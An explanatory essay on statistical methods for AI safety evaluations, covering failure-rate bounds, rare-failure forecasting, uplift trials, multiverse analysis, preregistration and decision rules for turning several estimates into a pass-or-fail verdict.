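A single failure can be evidence that a model has the lower of two possible failure rates. In a test of 520 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, so if the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, exactly one failure is about seven times as likely at the lower rate. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, exactly one failure is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate. Failing every model after one bad answer can therefore be a very strict threshold or a very lenient one, depending on the number of prompts.

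A more effective test can replace many prompts. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an attack procedure that breaks a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If a single attempt fails to break the model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts, on which a dangerous model fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean answers. But the developer has to know the attack's success rates on both kinds of model, so it must first try the procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report the result of such a trial.

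### When the prompts resemble each other

All of these bounds assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely. Suppose the 300 prompts consist of 30 templates with ten variants each. If the model always treats the variants of a template alike, the test contains only 30 independent observations, and the exact bound rises from 0.99% to 9.5%.

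For intermediate cases, a common correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the 300 prompts count as 158. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. Applied to this example, the two corrections give noticeably different bounds.

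| Correlation between variants | Effective number of prompts | Bound from the effective number | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.88% | 1.42% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

With a threshold of 1.5% and a correlation of 0.1, the AI model would pass under the beta-binomial model but fail under the cruder correction. A more serious problem is that the correlation cannot be estimated from a run with no failures, because there is no way to tell whether failures would have come in clusters. The developer has to estimate the correlation from other models that did fail, or assume a high value to be safe. The usual correction to the normal approximation for clustered questions does not help, because it is also zero when all the answers are alike.

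What can be concluded also depends on what counts as one trial. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the previous reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. In another of Kaur's examples, Anthropic sampled five answers from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported at least one harmful answer to 4 of the prompts (1.2%). Anthropic did not say how many of the five answers were harmful in each case, so the share of harmful answers could be anywhere from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%). With a threshold of 0.8%, Claude 2 would fail if each prompt counts as a trial but might pass if each answer does.

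### Extrapolating from near misses

A developer whose model will answer millions of questions may care about failures far too rare for any of these methods. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from prompts that have not yet caused one. A model that nearly always refuses a prompt may still have a tiny probability of answering it. Jones and colleagues calculate this probability for each test prompt, often directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text. They then look at how the highest probabilities increase with the number of prompts.

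The method takes the ten most dangerous prompts in the test, transforms their probabilities of causing a failure, and fits a straight line relating the results to the logarithm of the prompts' rarity. Under this fit, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a failure, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If this continues, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000, so the worst of the 100,000 would cause a failure about once in 2,400 attempts.

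Small errors grow quickly in such a calculation. If the exponent for 1,000 prompts were 6.4 instead of 6, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about once in 12,500 attempts. A threshold of one in 10,000 lies between the two forecasts, so the model would pass under one and fail under the other.

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect such a line for large samples, but a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line holds. An attacker who learns from failed attempts breaks the assumption about prompts, and the paper's misuse tests used attackers who didn't adapt.

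In those tests, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the failure probability of the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all of the transformed probabilities, underestimated it 72% of the time. These are good results for a forecast about prompts that nobody has tried, and the errors are more often overestimates, which are safer. But an error of up to tenfold is acceptable only if the forecast differs from the threshold by much more than a factor of ten. The exact bound can't be used for failures this rare, but it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

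### Nine successes among 153 novices

Trials with human participants have the same problem when few people succeed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet, and they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five practical tasks. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks, which 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) did with models and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did without.

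| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in completion rates | −1.4 percentage points | about −10 to +7 |
| Ratio of completion rates, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Ratio of completion rates, Bayesian model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Ratio of success rates on a typical new task, Bayesian model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Hong and colleagues specified in advance that their estimand was the risk difference, which is the difference in completion rates. They did not publish an interval for it, so the one in the table comes from applying a standard formula to their counts. The risk ratio, which divides one completion rate by the other, is a different estimand. Converting a threshold for one into a threshold for the other requires knowing what share of people succeed unaided. If a model raises success from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 2 percentage points.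 If it raises success from 50% to 60%, the ratio is 1.2 and the difference is 10 percentage points.

The estimates of 0.79 and 1.32 both measure the ratio of completion rates for the core sequence. They fall on opposite sides of 1 because the Bayesian model also uses results from the individual tasks. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including 69% compared with 55% on one of the core tasks. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so it pulls the estimate for the rare outcome towards the better results on those tasks. It also allows for differences in skill between participants.

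Unlike the observed ratio, the 1.42 estimates how much AI would help new participants with a similar task that was not in the trial. The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.

Borrowing information from other tasks is sensible when there are only nine successes. If one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without, the observed ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. However, Hong and colleagues chose the Bayesian approach after seeing how few people had succeeded. They compared four versions by how well each predicted held-out data, and the versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates. There is also some evidence that the effect differs between tasks. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for one core task, but the models frequently made mistakes on another. If AI helps with some tasks and hinders others, an average over tasks is weak evidence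 of whether a novice could complete a sequence that needs all of them.

The verdict depends on how an evaluator uses these numbers. If the threshold is a ratio of 2, every point estimate passes, but every interval includes 2. If the whole interval must be below 2.5, the Bayesian estimate for the core sequence passes and the observed ratio fails, although both estimate the same quantity.

Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the main outcome, but this is weak evidence that the models gave no dangerous help. They planned the trial assuming that 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Given the completion rate they observed without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with the planned 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 350 people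 in each group.

Excluding participants also changes one result. On the core task where AI seemed to help most, the difference was not significant among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among the 128 who attended regularly (P = 0.025). The second analysis estimates the effect under good attendance, but it loses some of the protection of randomisation because people may have dropped out for different reasons in each group.

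Counting partial progress gives more events. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, participants with AI were more likely to complete the step. For each task they analysed this way, the estimated probability that AI helped, from a model of progress, was between 81% and 96%. That supports a modest benefit, but progress through a task is a different estimand from completion. Progress would be the right estimand for a threshold only if someone else could finish the work, or if the novice would have finished it with more time.

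### Expert trials close to a twofold signal

Anthropic's trials with experts measure uplift as a ratio of average scores. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task, and graders marked it on a rubric. According to Anthropic's card for the model, it would have been an important signal of increasing capability if participants using the model had averaged either more than twice the score of those with only the internet or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. A single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

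| Model | Average score with the model | Uplift over its control group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 times | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 times | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5's ratio of 1.97 was just below the twofold signal. It implies that the control group averaged about 0.339, and an average of 0.333 would have put the ratio above 2. The text of the card gives neither group sizes nor intervals. If each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, a 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. Such a trial could not distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even from 1.82. Ten is plausible because an earlier Anthropic trial, with different participants and a different task, had groups of 8 to 10.

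The result also depends on the choice of control group. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and Anthropic compared each model with controls who had worked for the same time. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the Opus 4 controls' average would have given an apparent uplift of 2.4, above the threshold, but some of that uplift would have come from the two extra days.

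A ratio of scores also has a ceiling. The rubric's maximum is 1, so if the control group, which has only the internet, scores more than 0.5, no model can double its score. Giving everyone more time can raise the control group's score and make a twofold threshold harder to reach, even if the model is just as useful. For the earlier trial, Anthropic had judged uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable and 5 times or more a significant additional risk. A result between the two would be inconclusive, but uplift of 5 times is possible only if the control group scores 0.2 or less.

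When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it changed the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. The Opus 4.6 card's account of the trial does not mention the twofold criterion. It also gives slightly different results for Opus 4.5, with an average score of 0.61 instead of 0.668 and 5.6 critical failures instead of 5.8, and does not explain why. Compared with the control group's original average, 0.61 would be an uplift of only 1.8 times, though Anthropic may have revised that average too.

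The new threshold made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical failures, but it matters for the next model. *Section 2*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model averaged 4.3. This would have triggered the old signal but is far from triggering the new one.

Anthropic said it changed the threshold to 1.8 because that figure better represents the obstacles people face when they carry out a complex protocol. Simple arithmetic gives this some support. If each of the 18 possible failures occurs independently, only 0.6% of protocols have no failures when the average is 4.5, compared with 15% when it is 1.8. But failures probably cluster, because some participants are more skilled than others. In a beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.2, an average of 4.5 leaves 14% of protocols without a critical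 failure, so the old threshold would be about as demanding as the new one is under independence. The average alone can't show which of these assumptions is closer to the truth. The number of protocols without a critical failure would be more direct evidence of the danger.

In another trial in the same Anthropic card, twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology worked on creative research plans, with or without a model. The threshold did require at least some participants to succeed fully, along with a significant difference between the groups. Those with a model scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan likely to succeed. If ten of the twenty had a model and none succeeded, the exact upper bound on the true success rate is 26%.

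## How is dependence on the estimator tested?

A verdict depends on the estimator if another defensible analysis of the same data would reverse it, so the most direct test is to run the other analyses. Before seeing any results, the evaluator writes down the estimand and lists the defensible specifications (complete sets of analysis choices). The evaluator then runs them all on the same data and reports every estimate, every verdict and the choices that change the verdict.

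The first step is to define the estimand, the quantity being estimated, because two analyses of different quantities can both be right. *Position* (2025) proposes an "evaluation card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means and how they think the tasks are structured. METR's alternative fits for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's three breakpoints for Mythos Preview are small-scale examples of the steps that follow.

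### Running every defensible analysis

The methods come from psychology. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency*. It repeats a test on every data set that reasonable preparation of the raw data could produce. They reexamined a study of 275 women which had reported that fertility affected religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had made five debatable choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. Combining the reasonable alternatives gave 120 data sets, and only 7 of them produced a significant result, when about six would on average if there were no effect.

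In a second study, 88 of 210 data sets gave a significant result, and much of the variation came from how women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" were classified. The original researchers had counted them as single. Counting them as in a relationship made most of the significant results disappear. Steegen et al. recommend rewording that answer option in future studies, which would remove the need to choose.

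Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, varied the statistical model as well as the data. They included a specification only if it fit the theory, was statistically valid and did not duplicate another. For the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, they found 1,728 such specifications. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 specifications supported the original finding.

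A specification curve plots all the estimates from lowest to highest and shows underneath which choices produced each one. For a pass-fail decision, the evaluator can add the threshold as a horizontal line and see which choices cluster on each side. The charts in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) mark only the three choices that most often overturn a result, which keeps a long list readable. The report should also include analyses that crash. In *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse analysis of text-classification methods, one language model failed completely in 36 cases.

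Simonsohn and colleagues also test the curve as a whole. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes, so that any link between names and deaths is due to chance, and rerun all 1,728 specifications. Repeating this many times shows what curves look like when there is no effect, but a safety threshold is rarely zero. A trial could show beyond doubt that a model helps novices and still leave open whether it helps them twice as much as the internet does.

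### Twenty-nine teams, one data set

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tested how much careful analysts differ. They asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. All the teams used the same records of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Each team chose its own method, received comments on it from other teams, and could revise it before seeing those teams' results.

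The final estimates were odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, and ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their methods explained the spread.

Most of the estimates were closer together than the full range suggests, with 24 of the 29 between 1.02 and 1.48. With a threshold of 1.35, though, 17 teams would have passed the referees and 12 would have failed them. Nobody would have seen this problem from the confidence intervals. One team's interval ran from 1.20 to 1.21 and another's from 1.70 to 1.72. Neither team accounted for the same players and referees appearing in many pairs, which probably made both intervals far too narrow.

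Some of the spread may come from differences in the estimand. Twenty teams controlled for a player's position and nine did not, and comparing defenders only with other defenders answers a slightly different question from comparing all players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which used AI systems as the analysts, reports that fixing the estimand helps but still leaves more defensible analyses than people can practically review.

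### Nine passes and three fails

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model passes if it completes fewer than 20% of attempts at a set of harmful tasks. The evaluator records 400 attempts, of which 72 succeed. The test software crashed during 60 of the others. The evaluator has listed four rules for excluding attempts and three ways to calculate the success rate, which makes twelve specifications.

| Exclusion rule | All attempts pooled | Average of task rates | Regression with task difficulty |
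|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 400 attempts | 18.0% | 18.6% | 18.3% |
| Drop 10 with unclear grading | 17.9% | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| Drop 8 accidental duplicates | 18.1% | 18.7% | 18.4% |
| Drop 60 that crashed | 21.2% | 21.9% | 21.5% |

The model passes under nine specifications and fails under three. All three drop the crashed attempts, and the method of calculation never changes the verdict. The evaluator therefore only needs to determine why the software crashed. If the crashes had nothing to do with the model, they hid some successes and the evaluator should drop those attempts. If the model's own faulty commands caused the crashes, those attempts are real failures and the evaluator should keep them.

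The model passes in 75% of the analyses, but this does not mean it has a 75% probability of being safe, because the share depends on how many harmless variants the evaluator happened to list. The first three exclusion rules give nearly the same answers. With the same model and data, an evaluator who kept only one of those three would have three passes out of six, and one who added six trivial rules to the full list would have 27 out of 30.

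A probability of safety has to come from evidence about the crashes, not from the number of rows in the table. If the evaluator reads some logs and concludes there is a 60% chance that the crashes were unrelated to the model, the chance that the model is on the safe side of the threshold is about 40%, ignoring sampling noise.

The nine passes are not independent evidence, because the estimates use almost the same attempts. If the model happened to do worse than usual in those attempts, all nine estimates are too low. The 95% interval for the first estimate runs from about 14% to 22%, and the model could exceed the threshold even if all twelve specifications passed it. Steegen et al. stress that a multiverse analysis doesn't give a single number for the strength of the evidence, although they consider averaging the p-values a reasonable first step when all the choices are equally plausible.

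### Simulation with a known true value

Running every specification shows that the estimates disagree but doesn't show which one is right. In a simulation, the evaluator chooses the true value, generates artificial test results from it, and counts how often each estimator gives the wrong verdict. The earlier comparison of the two pass@k formulas at true success rates of 10% and 15% was a check of this kind.

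For the crashes, the evaluator can simulate both explanations, with 15% of the 400 attempts crashing in each.

| Cause of the crashes | True success rate | Correct verdict | Wrong if crashes count as failures | Wrong if crashes are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 22% | fail | 73% | 18% |
| The model's own errors | 18% | pass | 16% | 70% |

Each rule works fairly well under one explanation and badly under the other. The simulation measures how much worse the wrong rule performs, but it can't show which explanation is true, because the evaluator built both into it.

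Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, apply the same idea to a whole testing programme. In their model, each AI system has a true level of danger, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests can miss a danger but can't detect one that is absent. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing a system that has crossed the threshold is

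e^(−r × d),

where r is the sensitivity and d is how far the system is above the threshold. With r at 2, the tests miss a system half a unit above the threshold 37% of the time and one that is 1.5 units above it 5% of the time. The estimate can only be too low, so false passes are most common just above the threshold. These figures are only as good as the value of r, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it accurately will usually be hard.

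A simpler precaution is to try the analysis software on data with an obvious right answer. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of AI systems that make fast decisions in a video game and a conveyor simulator, ran every script on positive and negative controls before applying it to the study's results. Such controls can expose a bug but are usually too clear-cut to reveal a small bias near the threshold.

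### Predicting held-out tasks

An evaluator can also check how well each estimator predicts real results that were withheld from it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) did this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. On 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy, a logistic curve with a common slope predicted better than METR's standard method, in line with METR's own comparison. Two models that let difficulty rise unevenly with task length did better still.

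The flexible models also show that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks taking 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. A small gain in ability can therefore lift a system's time horizon from 4 minutes to 15. If a threshold were set in that range, small errors could easily change whether a system passes.

The estimator that predicts best on average may not predict best near the threshold. Suppose 90 of 100 hidden tasks are short and 10 are about as long as the threshold. Estimator A has an average squared error of 0.05 on the short tasks and 0.30 on the long ones, while estimator B has 0.07 and 0.20. A has the lower overall error, 0.075 compared with 0.083, but B is much better on the long tasks, where the verdict is decided. Nguyen and Fithian partly address this with Murphy diagrams, which show the error separately for each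 probability at which a decision might change. The diagrams help in choosing between a 50% and an 80% horizon, but they can't make up for a shortage of long tasks.

Checking an estimator's predictions against hidden data does not test the scoring and exclusion rules. An evaluator who counts crashes as failures will count them as failures in the hidden data too, so the estimator can predict those results perfectly and still underestimate the model's ability.

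### The breakdown value

A third check is to find the breakdown value, which is how far an assumption must move before the verdict changes. In the crash example, the model reaches the 20% threshold with 80 successes in 400 attempts, 8 more than the evaluator recorded. The verdict would therefore change if the model had succeeded in 8 of the 60 crashed attempts, or 13%. It succeeded in 21% of the attempts that didn't crash, so this is plausible and the pass is fragile. If only seven attempts had crashed, the model would have passed even if it had succeeded in all of them.

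The same calculation applies to the speed of AI progress. In Redwood Research's formula, staff who work four times as fast double the rate of progress if the exponent for labour is at least 0.66. Reporting this cutoff lets readers who disagree about the exponent check which verdict follows from their own value.

A breakdown value doesn't measure how likely the assumption is to be off by that much. It can also miss the combined effect of smaller changes. If five of the crashed attempts would have succeeded and a second grader changed three recorded failures to successes, the model would reach 80 successes, although neither change would be enough alone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which scores the validity of other studies, calculates how its conclusions would change with a stricter and a more generous rater. This resembles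 a breakdown check, but it tests two alternative settings instead of finding the point at which a conclusion changes.

### Who chooses the list?

The list of specifications is itself a choice, so a developer who wants a pass can pad it with variants that pass or, more effectively, leave out the one that fails. Without the rule that drops crashes, the table above would show nine passes out of nine. Steegen et al. accept that listing the options is subjective, but they consider it more misleading to present a single analysis. That is a fair argument against relying on one analysis, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the list to get a pass.

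In preregistration, the evaluator deposits the list of specifications in a public archive before collecting data, so nobody can quietly remove one that gives an unwelcome result. Registering a single estimator isn't enough, because the verdict may still depend on an arbitrary choice, even if it was made in advance. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore suggest registering the whole specification curve.

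Registered plans can also be wrong or not be carried out. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models withhold medical information, had a registered rule to revise one of its scoring prompts if the scores agreed too little with physicians' judgements. The researchers never ran the check, because only 7 of the 100 responses the physicians had reviewed had the relevant scores. The paper discloses this in its list of departures from the plan.

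Preregistration can't add specifications that the team overlooked or didn't want to consider. To find these, the developer can ask outsiders to nominate specifications before the test, including people whom a false pass would harm. AI systems can now propose many more, but *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* warns that these systems may share blind spots from their training data.

When evaluators publish their data, others can add specifications later. Nguyen and Fithian could fit new models to METR's results because METR had released them. They needed only a record of which AI system attempted which task, whether it succeeded, how long the task takes a person and which family the task belongs to. An evaluator could publish a table of this information without revealing the tasks, which matters when the tasks are dangerous or when developers might train on them. The table would also have to mark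 crashed attempts so that outsiders could test the rule that decides the verdict in the example.

### What AI evaluators have registered

AI evaluations that registered a test of their own thresholds in advance are hard to find. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The closest example is Gringras's own experiment, which used six models and 60,112 scored responses to measure whether the software around a model changes its safety scores. Gringras registered in advance that a change would count as negligible if it was reliably within 2 percentage points either way. Averaged over models and benchmarks, two kinds of software stayed within that margin, and a third, which splits a question into parts, lowered safety scores by 7.3 points.

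The plan for the specification curve lists 29 analysis choices. Even with only two options each, they would produce more than 500 million specifications, so Gringras ran a main curve of 18 specifications, which varied three choices, and an exploratory curve of 384, which varied nine. Replacing the AI judge with a simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. This counts as dependence on the estimator only if a keyword search is a defensible way to score safety, and its disagreement with the AI judge is a reason to doubt that it is.

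Gringras varied the analysis, but the margin is also a threshold that could be varied. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) has a registered protocol to vary thresholds within bands fixed in advance and measure how often they block safe systems or let dangerous ones through. It has no results yet.

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) reports results for different thresholds, where the threshold is the score above which a response counts as showing a risky behaviour. As the researchers raised it from 0.1 to 0.5, the ranking of 11 models hardly changed, but the share of responses that counted as risky fell steadily for every model. They took the stable ranking as support for their default of 0.3. That is reasonable support if the goal is to compare models, but a developer who must keep the risky share below a fixed limit could turn a fail into a pass by raising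 the threshold.

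## Which rule turns several estimates into one verdict?

No rule is best for every evaluation. Taking the highest estimate suits tests that can miss a danger but can't falsely detect one. If a test can make both errors, weighing the probability of danger against how harmful each mistake would be is better, provided someone can defend the numbers. Medians and means don't account for one mistake being worse than the other.

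Suppose an evaluator measures uplift as the factor by which access to a model multiplies novices' success at a dangerous task, and the model passes if that factor is below 2. Four defensible analyses of the same small trial give 0.8, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.9. Each estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from a third of the estimate to three times it, about as wide as the interval for the observed ratio in Hong and colleagues' biology trial.

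| Rule | Value compared with 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One primary estimator, chosen in advance | 0.8, 1.4, 2.2 or 3.9 | depends on the choice |
| Geometric mean | 1.76 | pass |
| Median | 1.8 | pass |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.08 | fail |
| Maximum | 3.9 | fail |
| Upper confidence bound of the lowest estimate | 2.4 | fail |
| Three-way verdict | 0.8 to 3.9 | undetermined |

### Picking one estimate or averaging them

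Naming a primary estimator before the test prevents anyone from picking a convenient estimate afterwards. It also lets the evaluator simulate that estimator's error rates in advance. But if the estimator is biased, the other three analyses cannot correct it. The developer can also use results from earlier models to pick a favorable estimator, because the one that gave the lowest value last time will probably do so again. Preregistration doesn't prevent this, so someone other than the developer should choose the estimator.

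With an odd number of estimates, comparing the median with the threshold is the same as taking a majority vote. Here the vote is tied, and the model passes because 1.4 is further from 2 than 2.2 is. The median's advantage is that one faulty analysis can't move it far. If a bug turned 3.9 into 39, the median would still be 1.8, but it would also be 1.8 if 39 were correct. A fifth estimate would break the tie and decide the verdict. An estimate of 1.3 would lower the median to 1.4, and one of 2.3 would raise it to 2.2.

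The arithmetic mean has a better justification if harm grows in proportion to uplift. If exactly one of the four analyses is right, and each is equally likely to be, the mean is the expected uplift. However, the verdict can depend on which rate the evaluator puts in the numerator. Dividing the unaided success rate by the rate with the model turns the four estimates into 1.25, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.26. The threshold of 2 becomes 0.5, and lower values mean greater danger. The mean of the inverted ratios is 0.67, so the model passes, although it failed when the mean of the original ratios was 2.08.

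The geometric mean gives the same verdict either way, which makes it the more natural average for ratios. But a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other estimates are, and small tests of rare events often produce zeros. Adding a near-copy of an existing analysis can also shift either average enough to change the verdict. For example, adding an estimate of 1.5 lowers the arithmetic mean to 1.96, so the model passes, while adding a second estimate of 3.9 raises the geometric mean to 2.06, so it fails.

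### Taking the maximum

The best argument for using the highest estimate comes from the model by Bova and colleagues, in which tests can miss a danger but can't detect one that is absent. Each detection therefore sets a lower bound on how dangerous the system is, and taking the median would discard the highest bound, which is the most informative.

Even the maximum is too low on average in this model. If the tests have the same sensitivity r at every level of danger, the average shortfall is

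(1 − e^(−r × y)) / r,

where y is the system's true level. With r at 2, the shortfall approaches half a unit for very dangerous systems. Bova and colleagues also let sensitivity change from one level to another. Suppose the threshold is 3, the system's true level is 4, and the tests have a sensitivity of 2 below the threshold but only 0.5 above it. They then miss the crossing 61% of the time, compared with 14% if the sensitivity were 2 throughout. More tests for lesser dangers would leave the 61% unchanged. Only better tests for dangers above the threshold would reduce it.

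By contrast, each of the four uplift analyses can overestimate as well as underestimate. Suppose a model's true uplift is 1.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single estimate would exceed 2 in 16% of trials, the highest of four in 50%, and the highest of ten in 82%. Analyses of the same data share much of their error, so their maximum would still rise as more analyses were added, but less steeply.

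Adding an estimator can raise the maximum but never lower it. A critic who wants a failing verdict can therefore keep adding estimators, and a developer who wants a pass has a reason to run as few as possible. Fixing the list of estimators in advance limits both problems.

### Requiring a margin or leaving the verdict open

A confidence-bound rule passes a model only if the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval is below the threshold. In the example, the model fails under all four analyses, since even the estimate of 0.8 has an upper bound of 2.4. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't get a pass just by running a small trial. The model would pass in a trial about one and a half times as large if the primary estimate were 0.8, but it would need one almost ten times as large if the primary estimate were 1.4.

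The bound accounts for sampling noise but not for the choice of analysis. A developer can reduce it by treating related attempts as independent or by choosing a lower confidence level. For the first estimate, using an 80% interval instead of a 95% one would reduce the bound from 2.4 to 1.6.

Alternatively, the evaluator can choose among three verdicts: pass if every estimate is below the threshold, fail if every estimate is above it, and undetermined otherwise. The example is undetermined, which accurately describes the evidence and is a reason to collect more.

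After an undetermined verdict, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. The rule is equivalent to comparing the lowest estimate with the threshold if the developer may release undetermined models, and the highest if it must hold them back. The third verdict is therefore useful only if the developer has agreed to interim safeguards and a deadline for collecting more data. A single extreme estimate can also be enough to turn a clear pass or fail into an undetermined verdict.

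### Weighing probability against cost

Decision theory starts from the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the true value is above the threshold. Passing the model has an expected cost of p × (cost of a false pass), and failing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The developer should fail the model when the first is larger. Rearranging gives

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of false pass).

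To get p from several estimates, the evaluator weights each analysis by the probability that it is right. Suppose four analyses estimate uplift at 0.8, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.9, and their weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05. The probability that uplift exceeds 2 is then 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10 and the model fails. If it is three times as bad, the cutoff is 0.25 and the model passes. The verdict changes when a false pass is four times as bad, because the cutoff is then 0.20.

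This calculation treats the correct analysis as exact, but any analysis of a small trial is uncertain. Even if the analysis that gives 1.4 is the right one, there is a 26% chance that the true uplift is above 2, given the wide intervals in the example and assuming errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for such errors in all four analyses raises p to just over 0.25.

| How the evaluator calculates p | p | Cost ratio above which the model fails | Verdict if a false pass costs three times as much |
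|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no sampling noise | 0.50 | 1 | fail |
| Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05, no sampling noise | 0.20 | 4 | pass |
| The same weights with sampling noise | 0.25 | 2.9 | fail |

The model fails under all three calculations if a false pass is nine times as bad as a false fail. Anyone confident that the ratio is at least that high doesn't need to keep debating these weights.

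The rule usefully separates evidence, which determines p, from values, which determine the costs, but both p and the costs can be guesses. Because the weights must add up to 1, they exclude the possibility that all four analyses are wrong unless the evaluator adds it as a fifth option. Anyone who sees the results before setting the weights can choose weights that give the verdict they want. In the version without sampling noise, moving six percentage points of weight from 1.4 to 2.2 is enough to fail the model at a ratio of three.

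The developer has a similar incentive to understate the cost ratio, because it bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while other people may bear most of the loss from a false pass. Someone who represents those people should help set the ratio.

The formula also assumes that every false pass is equally bad. If harm instead grows with the distance above the threshold, the two highest estimates contribute 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 to the expected excess. About three quarters of the expected excess comes from the analysis the evaluator considers least likely to be right, so a dispute over whether its weight should be 5% or 2% would matter more than a dispute over the other three analyses.

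### When nobody can defend the weights

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, an approach for data that do not determine a single answer. The analyst first finds every value consistent with the data and the most credible assumptions, then adds stronger assumptions one at a time and reports how much each narrows the range.

In the earlier example, 72 of 400 attempts succeeded and 60 crashed. Without an assumption about the crashes, the success rate in this test could be anywhere from 18%, if all 60 would have failed, to 33%, if all 60 would have succeeded. If the evaluator assumes that the model would have succeeded no more often in the crashed attempts than in the others, the upper limit falls to 21%. That is still above the 20% threshold, so this assumption isn't enough for a pass.

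Such a range contains no probabilities, so the cost rule doesn't apply. One alternative is minimax regret, which means choosing the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision would have. If each kind of error causes a fixed loss, the regret from passing a dangerous model is the loss from a false pass, and the regret from failing a safe one is the loss from a false alarm. When the range includes the threshold, either error is possible, so the model fails if a false pass causes the greater loss.

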